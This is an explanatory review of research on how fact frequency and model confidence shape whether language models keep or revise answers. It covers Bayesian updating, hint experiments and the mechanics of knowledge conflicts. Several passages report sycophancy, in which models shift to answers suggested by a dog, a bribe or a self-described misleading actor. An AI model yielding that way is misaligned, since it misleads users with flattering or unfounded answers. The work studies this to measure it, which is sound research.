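# How fact frequency and model confidence affect whether language models revise their beliefs

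## What it means for a language model to hold and revise a belief

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Almost any current model will answer Warsaw when asked for the capital of Poland. Models learn this fact from training text that mentions Poland and Warsaw together, and they store it in their weights, the adjustable numbers that determine their output. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can answer from its weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt.

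There are four common ways to change the model's answer. Someone can put a document before the question that gives London as the capital, as in the example from *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). A user can object that the capital is Kraków. An engineer can edit a small part of the weights to change the model's answer about this one fact. Or a developer can train the model further on text that treats the false capital as true. Documents and objections are contextual evidence, which doesn't change the weights and lasts only for the conversation. An edit or further training changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards. Researchers call a contradiction between contextual evidence and parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict.

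Language models change some answers the first time they are challenged and rarely change others. Researchers often attribute this difference to how often the fact appeared in the training text and how confident the model is in it. Both are harder to measure than they sound.

### From training text to an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which correspond roughly to words, although a long word may take several. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the usual vocabulary size as 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Poland is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Warsaw" and spreads the rest over "Kraków", "a" (as in "a large city") and thousands of other tokens.

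Those probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its prediction with the token that follows, and adjust the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody labels the statements in the text as true or false, so a sentence that names London as the capital would make "London" more probable, just as one that names Warsaw does for "Warsaw".

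The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model on examples of good responses and often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. Even if this stage teaches the model no new facts about Poland, it can change how readily the model abandons a memorised answer when the prompt contradicts it. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, post-training changes how much models rely on memorised answers relative to the prompt, and the direction of the change differs between model families.

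Software can turn probabilities into text by taking the most probable token at every step or by drawing one at random, favouring more probable ones. Random drawing is why the same question can get different answers.

### Why "belief" and not "knowledge"

Philosophers traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief, so a model that answers "Kraków" every time does not know the capital of Poland. But that steady wrong answer is what someone correcting the model wants to change. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, chose the word "belief" for this reason, and the later version, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, describes it as a weaker term than "knowledge". They also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that even if we called a raccoon's inner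 state a "registration" or a "data-structure", we would still predict the animal's behaviour with the ordinary logic of belief. Using the word this way does not require a view about inner experience. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, take a similarly deflationary approach and examine whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

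For these experiments, a belief is an answer that a model gives with some consistency across wordings and contexts, so a single output is not enough to establish one. Belief revision is a change in that answer, or in its probability, after new evidence, pressure, editing or training. Hase and colleagues counted a belief as updated only when the output changed, and they acknowledge that this ignores changes in probability that leave the output the same. If the probability of "Warsaw" falls from 95% to 55%, it is still the model's most probable answer, but a smaller further drop could now change that.

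Hase and colleagues tested whether models of about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, gave the same answer when a question was reworded. For example, they asked which team a player plays for and which team the player is associated with. The two answers matched for 69.5% of pairs on one set of questions, but for only 25.8% on another, which varied both the names and the phrasing of the relation. On the first set, the answers matched 91.8% of the time when the model got the original question right and 61.4% when it got it wrong, so many of the wrong answers look more like guesses than settled false beliefs.

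They also tested implications. A model that accepts "a viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "a viper has a brain", and the models got such implied statements right 85.6% of the time. In the reverse direction, a model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models did so in only 16.5% of cases. A model can pass the forward test by having learned the two statements separately, but the backward test is harder to pass that way because it measures whether one answer constrains the other.

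Wording still affects the answers of newer models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models on four benchmarks. Overall accuracy barely changed, but answers to individual questions flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Models often answered correctly for at least one phrasing, which suggests that they had stored the fact but retrieved it unreliably. If a researcher words a question differently before and after presenting contradicting evidence, some apparent revisions will therefore be due to the wording rather than the evidence.

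The strongest evidence for describing language models as having beliefs comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Each case had 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the responses, they inferred a degree of belief between 0 and 1 for each case, then used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were much less accurate for weaker models. The tasks required judgement under uncertainty rather than recall of facts, as in the Warsaw example, so the result applies to factual beliefs only by analogy. It does suggest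 that the incoherence of small models from 2021 is a poor guide to how capable models behave now.

Smolin and Wilder also asked what a model's belief belongs to. They had two models reason about the same case several times and took repeated probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which reasoning text preceded them. A belief in this sense belongs partly to the weights, which all conversations share, and partly to the text already in a particular conversation.

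### How to count a fact

Fact frequency is how often a fact appears in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured it by counting the pretraining documents that mentioned both the entity (a person, place or thing) in a question and the entity in its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when this count was higher, and the researchers report both correlational and causal evidence for the relationship.

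*Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an experiment that may explain why repetition helps. Researchers added fictional facts to the pretraining data and tracked the probabilities the model gave them. Each exposure raised a fact's probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Varied wording also matters. In synthetic tests, a model trained on a fact in only one sentence template could fail to recall it when the question took another form.

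Size and frequency work together. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references automatically. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying either P or S by ten adds a fixed amount inside the brackets, so a well-covered topic can partly make up for a small model. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate room for, so that the facts interfere with one another; repetition strengthens a fact's signal and size lowers the noise.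 They offer this as motivation for the formula and not as a proof. S is also a rough stand-in, since a topic with more papers has more distinct facts to learn as well as more repetition of each.

Few companies publish their training data, so researchers often estimate roughly how frequently a fact appears in it. They usually use the subject's popularity, measured by page views of its Wikipedia article. Researchers with access to the data can get a better measure by counting mentions of the subject (Poland), mentions of the answer (Warsaw), or passages that mention both.

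Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built a way to compare these. They labelled some 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on it. The labels cover indirect mentions, so "the team" in an article on a quarterback counts as a mention of the Buffalo Bills, and "Buffalo" counts as a mention of the team or the city depending on the context. When they retrieved large numbers of passages by searching the text for an entity's known aliases, ignoring capital letters, as few as 27% were about the right entity, against more than 97% with their own index.

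LMEnt compared five indicators of whether its billion-parameter model would correctly answer a question from PopQA, a standard set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Three were counts of passages, those mentioning the subject, those mentioning the answer, and those mentioning both. The other two were page views for the subject and for the answer. Co-occurrence, the count of passages mentioning both, tracked accuracy best in this model and in three outside models trained on broader data. The LMEnt models answered about 7% of all the questions correctly but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

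Gottesman and colleagues report the correlation but do not test its cause. An obvious candidate is that a model can learn a fact only from text that contains both its subject and its object. A passage about Polish cooking adds to the count for Poland but contains nothing about its capital. Page views are an even less direct measure, since they record what people look up rather than what the model was trained on. Co-occurrence still overcounts, because a passage can mention Poland and Warsaw without stating that Warsaw is the capital.

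A fact's frequency does not fully determine whether a model knows it. Between checkpoints of the same training run, the LMEnt model forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that had appeared fewer than ten. For very frequent facts, it did better when the text referred to both entities by name instead of as "he" or "the city". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rises with the frequency of the name used in the question, but more strongly with the frequency of the entity under all its names.

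### Three measures of confidence

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods for measuring it into three families.

*Token probability* comes directly from the model's output. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens penalises long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

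*Agreement across samples* measures confidence using only the model's text output. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times with random sampling turned on, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and counts the answers in the largest group. Nine answers of "Warsaw" and one of "Kraków" indicate more confidence than an even split.

*Self-report* measures confidence by asking the model how confident it is in an answer. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model its earlier answer and a choice of ten labels, from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9).

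A confidence measure is calibrated if its values match accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The usual score is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. But a model that is right 28% of the time and gives every answer 28% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody could use its confidence to pick out the correct answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

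*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared self-reported confidence with agreement across sampled answers. On 842 questions with an average accuracy of 28%, self-report had about half the calibration error of agreement, mostly because its adjusted values stayed near the average. But agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

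The measures can also contradict each other. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), self-reported confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing, and the three formats barely correlated. In the third format, a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. But models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where they had put their confidence at 90 or higher.

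Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer, even though it looks more objective than self-report. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of answers also changed. AUROC for token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while self-report stayed at 0.70, so which measure did better depended on the preceding text. Most of the change came from the instruction. A plausible reason is that a chat model would answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives little probability to an answer such as "Warsaw" as the first word, even if the sentence would end with it.

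The measures disagree because they capture different things. Token probability applies to one exact string at one position, while agreement pools all strings with the same meaning. Self-report is newly generated text, which post-training can shape independently of the answer it describes. The gap between measures may narrow as models improve. Ghosh and colleagues used only models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other responses combined. A weak link between self-reported confidence and revision in a small model may therefore be due more to how the model reports its confidence than to the belief itself.

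### Frequency, confidence and resistance

Fact frequency is a property of the training data, and anyone with the text could count it without running the model. Confidence is a property of the model given a particular prompt. Resistance is a behaviour, the model's tendency to keep its answer when someone challenges it.

A fact's frequency in the training data, a model's confidence in it and the model's resistance to revising it don't always rise together. Thousands of pages may give the population of Warsaw but disagree about the figure, leaving the model unsure even though the topic is frequent. A model may also give up a confident answer at once because post-training has taught it to follow the documents that users supply, which is often what the user wants. Resistance may also have sources other than frequency and confidence. Sokol and colleagues separate how certain a belief is from how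 central it is, meaning how much else would have to change if it were false. That Madrid is the capital of Spain is about as certain as a fact gets, but far less would have to change if it were false than if 2 + 2 = 4 were false.

The simplest hypothesis is that repetition makes a model more confident in a fact, and that this confidence makes the model more resistant to revising it. Gottesman and colleagues found that frequent facts are harder to override with a contradicting prompt, which fits this hypothesis, but they measured only frequency and resistance, not confidence. Repetition might also increase resistance in another way, for instance by linking the fact to many others. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that measure frequency, confidence and resistance on the same facts.

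## How far evidence should move a belief, and a simple model of how far it does

Whether a model gives up an answer too easily depends on how much the new information should have changed its belief. Someone who knows that the capital of Poland is Warsaw should become only slightly less sure if a stranger says it is Kraków, but should change their answer if the Polish parliament announces that it has moved the capital. The usual standard for how much evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability.

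### Bayes' rule as addition

The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. In this form, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the answer is right) / P(evidence if the answer is wrong)

Suppose the answer must be either Warsaw or Kraków, and a user who gets such questions right four times in five says Kraków. The user would say this one time in five if the answer were Warsaw and four times in five if it were Kraków. The odds on Warsaw therefore fall by a factor of four, from 19:1 (a probability of 95%) to 4.75:1 (83%).

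Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good states this rule almost word for word in *Weight of Evidence*. Good was Alan Turing's statistical assistant during the Second World War, and in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) he recalls how Turing's codebreakers added up evidence in "decibans", each about the smallest change in evidence a person can sense. The figures below use natural logarithms, so one unit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. The user's claim has a weight of −1.4 for Warsaw.

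That weight is the same whatever the listener believed beforehand. Someone who began at 50% would fall to 20% on hearing the same user, a drop of 30 percentage points instead of 12, even though they took the user no more seriously. For this reason Good rejects the change in probability as a measure of support. A rise of 25 percentage points can take a hypothesis from 50% to 75% or from 75% to 100%, but the second change requires much stronger evidence.

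At a probability of exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite and no finite weight of evidence can move them. Weights can simply be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If two users have read the same mistaken web page, the second user's agreement adds little evidence.

### A nearly constant push

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how far a bare suggestion moves a model on this scale. They tested small models from three families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3) on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. For each model, they took 800 questions and picked one option per question as the target, correct or not, so that the model's initial probabilities for the targets were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1.

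They added a hint to each question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", or the same hint with "my friend" or "my dog" in place of the professor. The model reasoned in writing and then chose an option. They ran every prompt 500 times (200 for SmolLM3), with and without the hint, and used the share of runs that ended in the target as the target's probability.

On average, a hint raised the target's log-odds by about the same amount whether the model started out doubtful or fairly sure. When Guo and colleagues regressed the log-odds after the hint on the log-odds before it, they found slopes between 0.92 and 1.09, where 1 would mean a constant shift. The dog's hint raised the log-odds by 2.4 in Qwen, enough to take an option from 50% to 92%, and by 2.1 in Gemma. One of Qwen's reasoning traces includes the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor's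 hint raised the log-odds by 3.9 in Qwen and 3.4 in Gemma, and the friend's by about as much as the dog's.

Their constant-shift model is

new log-odds of the hinted answer = old log-odds + α + η

where α depends only on the source, and η depends on the question and the option suggested. The η term averages roughly zero at every level of initial probability between 10% and 90%, but it varies a lot from question to question. It is also fairly stable across sources: shifts under the dog hint correlated with shifts under the friend hint at 0.78 to 0.89. Knowing how a question responded to two sources cut the error in predicting its response to a third by a factor of three to four. So two answers that a model gives with equal confidence can differ in how easily a hint moves them, and the difference is not just noise.

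The hint mostly preserves the relative probabilities of the other options. If a model gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, a push of 2 towards C changes these to 37%, 18% and 45%. A is still twice as probable as B, but C is now the most probable answer.

### The right form with the wrong weights

Like Bayes' rule, the constant-shift model adds a fixed amount to whatever the language model believed before. A language model that follows it could be a perfect Bayesian if the amount matches the source's reliability. Guo and colleagues tested this with Qwen and Gemma by describing a predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. This predictor names a given option with probability r if that option is right and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong, so the weight of its prediction is log(3r/(1 − r)). At 25% accuracy, the predictor is guessing and the weight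 is zero. Below 25%, its prediction counts against the option it names.

| Accuracy stated in the prompt | Shift under Bayes' rule | Mean shift in Gemma | Mean shift in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Gemma hardly responded to the stated accuracy. Qwen responded somewhat, and its response at 95% accuracy was almost exactly right, so a test that used only reliable sources would have made it look like a good Bayesian. Both models moved towards the option named by a predictor that the prompt described as always wrong.

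Direct wording could move the models away from an option. "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" lowered the option's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the suggested option's log-odds by about 0.44 in both. When the hint appeared in a retrieved web page, a warning not to rely on the page reduced the shift by 1 to 2 units but left it well above zero. Some measures of sycophancy, such as *BASIL* (2025), likewise compare a model's revision with the one Bayes' rule gives.

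Reward training is one possible cause. Developers who reward preferred answers often also penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If agreeing with a hint earns a reward R and the penalty has strength β, the optimal policy adds R/β to the model's earlier log-odds of giving the hinted answer to the same prompt, whatever the question or source. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network this way, with equal rewards for following an informative source and a worthless one. Afterwards, the worthless source also swayed the network substantially. They had no access to the training histories of Qwen or Gemma, so they could not check whether the same thing had happened in those models.

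Their evidence for a constant shift covers initial probabilities from 10% to 90%, and the probability of an answer like Warsaw is well above that range. The measured shift shrinks near certainty, but it would shrink even if the true shift were constant, because 500 runs cannot measure log-odds above about 6.9. The models were also small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found, across five model families, that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they revise their probabilities, so a dog may well have less influence on a leading model today.

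### Why confident answers flip less often

Suppose again that there are two options, and that a challenge lowers the log-odds of the model's answer by 2. An answer at 95% starts with log-odds of 2.94 and ends at 0.94, a probability of about 72%, so the model keeps it. An answer at 70% starts at 0.85 and ends at −1.15, or about 24%, so the model switches to the other option. The model switches whenever its answer starts below about 88%.

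Because the push was identical in both cases, a lower flip rate on confident answers doesn't show that the model gave the challenge less weight. The push also weakened the 95% answer, so with random sampling the model will now give the other option 28% of the time instead of 5%.

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) measured how strongly a model initially favoured the truth separately from how far pressure moved it. They tested 56 models with up to 32 billion parameters on two-option questions where the model initially preferred the true answer, then added pressure such as a user's stated belief, an expert's endorsement or a bribe. Instruction-tuned models flipped to the wrong answer 16.3% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the pretrained versions of the same models on the same questions. In the median case, pressure moved the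 tuned models 2.7 log units further towards the wrong answer than the pretrained ones, but they had started 10.75 units more in favour of the truth.

Part of that difference is due to scale, because the tuned models' preferences are more extreme overall. When De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by the spread of the model's own preferences, the difference in sensitivity was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the advantage in starting point remained large. The comparison uses only 87 distinct questions. Tuning also did not help every model. In 6 of 23 pairs, the tuned version was more vulnerable to its most damaging form of pressure, and five of those six pairs had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

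Confidence protects an answer only to the extent that the model keeps its prior when new information arrives. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) multiply the old log-odds by a weight, which is 1 for a Bayesian. They measured weights of only 0.20 to 0.65 in nine models on arithmetic problems. With a weight of 0.4, the push of 2 would lower the 95% answer to 31% and flip it. Their result conflicts with the slopes near 1 that Guo and colleagues found, possibly because the methods differ. Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities directly at the answer position, whereas Guo and colleagues let the models reason first and counted their final choices.

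### What a rational revision would require

Bayes' rule gives a clear answer when the predictor is specified and there are four options. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) show in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it is much harder to apply to ordinary facts. They still take Bayesian reasoning as the best available standard, partly because agents who follow it do better when they bet on what will happen. An older tradition in philosophy treats belief as all or nothing and holds that an agent who meets a contradiction should give up the beliefs that explain least, but philosophers have not agreed on how to identify those beliefs.

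One difficulty is that beliefs are connected. If Warsaw is no longer the capital, the model should also reconsider where the Polish parliament sits and where most embassies are. Often nobody can say what the new probabilities should be. A rational agent that learns a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change its estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but even experts could disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues also imagine an agent learning from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the agent can't tell which from the new fact alone.

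To have exact correct answers to compare a language model's with, they built an artificial world. They generated sentences about people and things in which some properties make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a small language model on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. Then they edited the language model's weights to change single facts and compared its answers with the Bayesian model's. The language model always got the edited fact right, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, it got that answer right in 1% of cases. For instance, after an edit to where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied, the model should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model had only 83 million parameters and handled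 words like "not" and "or" incoherently even before the edits, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about larger models.

It is also unclear which prior a model should start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists "the problem of the priors" among the questions that divide Bayesians. In Good's courtroom example, the initial probability that the accused is guilty is far smaller if the jury treats the accused as a random person in the world than as a random person in the village where the crime took place. Background beliefs can also change the weight of the evidence, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same observation. Hase and colleagues argue that a researcher would need to find out what else a model believes before calling its revision irrational.

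Most experiments avoid this problem by taking the model's own initial probability as the prior. They can then test whether the model revised consistently, but not whether its initial confidence was justified. For example, a model might give an answer 99% probability when it is right on only 80% of similar questions. Good evidence with a weight of 2 against the answer lowers that probability to 93%, so the model keeps its answer. Starting from 80%, it would have ended at 35% and changed its answer. The model follows Bayes' rule but still revises too little because its prior was too high. De Marez and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that training a model to be less overconfident might also weaken its resistance to false claims.

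Some philosophers doubt that a model has a prior in the required sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) objects that a model's probabilities attach to words, not propositions, and so do not measure how strongly the model believes anything. Hase and colleagues add that, in practice, nobody knows whether a model's token probabilities or its self-reports reflect its actual uncertainty.

The weight of the new evidence can be just as unclear. A typical edit is a statement such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or context. A developer correcting a model wants it to accept the statement however strongly it believed otherwise, but may want it to reject the same statement from a user. Hase and colleagues conclude that the task has no definite right answer until someone specifies which behaviour they want.

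### Predictions

If the constant-shift model is right, plotting an answer's log-odds after a challenge against its log-odds before the challenge should give a line with a slope of 1. A more persuasive source should lower the whole line without changing its slope. A slope below 1 would mean that the language model underweights its prior belief, and a slope above 1 would mean that a challenge reduces the log-odds of its confident answers less than those of its other answers.

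How often a fact appears in the training data may affect how well it resists a challenge, even apart from the model's confidence in it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses the example of an observer who starts with no view about a coin. After k heads in n tosses, this observer should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Two heads in two tosses give 75%, and so do 74 heads in 98 tosses. Ten tails in a row would then lower the first estimate to 21% but the second only to 68%. If a fact that appears in thousands of documents is like the longer record, it will resist a challenge more than a rarer fact held with equal confidence. The two facts should respond alike if repetition protects a fact only by raising the model's confidence.

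A model's own earlier answer contains no new evidence about Poland, so seeing it again before a challenge should not change a Bayesian's belief. Neither should hearing the same user repeat the same objection. A model that instead lowers its log-odds by 2 each time the user objects would go from 95% confidence to 72%, and then to 26%.

When developers edit a model's weights to change a fact, its answers to related questions should change along with the targeted fact. If the edited model gives Kraków as Poland's capital but still places the government and embassies in Warsaw without explanation, it has not revised its beliefs as a rational agent would.

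## Experiments on models whose training data can be searched

A few groups have published both a model and the text they trained it on, so researchers can count how often a fact appears instead of estimating it. Other groups have trained small models on text they wrote themselves, which lets them choose exactly how often each fact appears.

### False capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, worked mainly with Pythia, a family of open models whose training text, the Pile, contains 210 million documents. They paired each of 248 countries with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts, including some with alternative names. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. The model answered in a full sentence, and the researchers checked whether it contained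 London or Warsaw.

They also counted how often the Pile mentions each country, each city and each country-city pair, and sorted the prompts into ten groups by frequency. The more often the Pile mentioned a country, the more often the model kept to its true capital. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the true capital more often overall. As model size increased, models began keeping to the true capital for the most frequent countries first, then for rarer ones. GPT-2 models behaved similarly, but their training data are not public, so the Pile counts are only a stand-in.

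Models also adopted a false capital more readily when it was an obscure city, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than when it was a frequently mentioned one, such as Beijing. This held for both rare and frequent countries. A plausible reason is that the model also knows Beijing as the capital of China, so the claim that it is the capital of Poland contradicts two well-learned facts instead of one. How resistant a fact appears therefore depends partly on which false answer the researcher chooses.

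The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the true capital for 43% of the prompts and the false one for 26%, so nearly a third of its answers contained neither. It had no post-training, so it had learned to continue a text but not to answer a user. If a document opens by giving London as the capital of Poland, "London" may well be the best guess for how it continues. Yu and colleagues describe the prompt as ambiguous between continuing the text and answering a user.

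### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that settle the conflict. A language model of this kind has a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all. Each head adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can calculate the difference between how much a single head raises the score of "Warsaw" and how much it raises the score of "London".

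They did this for 100 prompts where the model had given the true capital and 100 where it had given the false one. Some heads consistently favoured the memorised city (memory heads), and others favoured the city in the prompt (in-context heads).

To check that these heads influence the answer, they multiplied one head's output by a constant. A constant of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative number reverses it. When they multiplied one memory head by −0.7, the share of false capitals over the whole set of prompts rose from 26% to 86.2%, and that of true capitals fell from 43% to 4%. The abstract gives 88% for the most successful case.

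Getting the model to answer from what it had learned in training was much harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of answers that gave the true capital only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the feed-forward layers between the attention layers also store facts.

Reversing the memory head removed the effect of frequency, and the model adopted false capitals about equally often for rare and frequent countries. Amplifying an in-context head instead left the effect in place. So in this model, much of frequency's protective effect on capitals seems to depend on one head. That head is specific to geography, though. The tokens it promotes most are largely place names, and the same intervention failed on a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a product. On those facts, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and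 more that were neither.

### How resistance develops during training

Gottesman and colleagues, whose labelled Wikipedia counts indirect mentions as well as names, saved their models throughout training, so they could track how resistance developed. They tested versions of a billion-parameter model saved every 100,000 training steps over six passes through the text (epochs). They used the PopQA questions that at least one of these versions had answered correctly. For each question, they picked up to 50 false answers of the right type that also appeared somewhere with the subject. The prompt stated the false fact and then began the same sentence again, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The override succeeded if the model continued with the false answer, in this case "Rome".

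The researchers compared weakly associated facts, whose subject and answer had appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps, with strongly associated facts, where this had happened in 100 or more. At the first test, after 10,000 steps, overrides succeeded 58–78% of the time. After about one epoch, the strongly associated facts had become hard to override. The weakly associated facts became harder to override after the first epoch, easier in the middle of training, and harder again at the end.

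The high success rate at the start is weak evidence of revision, since a model that has trained on a tenth of its text once has few facts to revise. However, *LMEnt*'s timeline fits the recall results in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), where frequency already predicts which facts a model knows early in pretraining and predicts this better as training continues.

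How often the false answer appeared with the subject in the training text also mattered, though less. When Rome was often mentioned with France, for example, the model was less likely to accept Rome as the French capital. One might have expected the opposite, since the model already links the two names. Perhaps the model learns that they are related in some other way, because many passages mention them together but never as country and capital.

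In a second analysis, they counted how often the model's answer to a question had flipped between right and wrong across six saved versions, leaving out the first third of training and any question whose result never changed. The more an answer had flipped, the more easily a prompt could override it in the final model. The constant-shift model would predict this if flipping is a sign of low confidence. When a model only slightly prefers one answer, a small change to the weights can reverse that preference, and so can a small influence from the prompt.

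A simpler explanation could account for part of both results. A question qualified if any one of the saved versions had answered it correctly, so the version being tested may have forgotten the answer or not yet learned it. In that case, there was no belief for the prompt to override. This is most likely for rare facts and facts that flipped often.

### Why confidence alone does not protect an answer

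In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 50,000 people, because a researcher cannot change one property of Wikipedia and hold the rest fixed. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on short biographies and varied how the text presented the people. Then they gave the model a new biography of someone it had learned about, with the details altered, and checked whether it answered from that biography or from memory.

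| Training text | Can the model use a document about a new person? | Which source wins in a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Each person described once per document | No | Memory |
| Each person described twice, always consistently | Yes | The document, even for well-learned facts |
| Described twice, 1% of details altered in the first description | Poorly by the end (31.5% correct) | Memory, once the model has learned the facts |
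| The same, but with some people far more frequent than others | Mostly (84.0% correct) | Memory for frequent people, the document for rare ones |

When documents repeat facts, the model learns to copy them from earlier in the text. It can predict the first mention of a person's birth city only from memory, but it can copy the second mention from the first. Copying works for any person, so the model learns it sooner than it learns the details of 50,000 people. If the text never contradicts itself, copying never fails, so training does not teach the model to favor its memory over the text.

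Altering 1% of the details makes a model that copies the earlier mention wrong about 1% of the time. Once the model's memory is more accurate than that, it predicts the text better by ignoring the earlier mention. Kim and colleagues say this probably explains the shift towards memory.

The two models were almost equally confident. Without a document in the prompt, the model trained on consistent text gave the correct details an average probability of 0.998, and the model trained with 1% inconsistency gave them 0.997. But when a document contradicted what they had learned in training, the first model followed the document, while the second came to follow what it had learned. This is a counterexample to the hypothesis that repetition makes a model confident and confidence makes it resist revision. The model also has to learn, from text that is sometimes wrong, that the text in its context can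 be less reliable than what it learned earlier.

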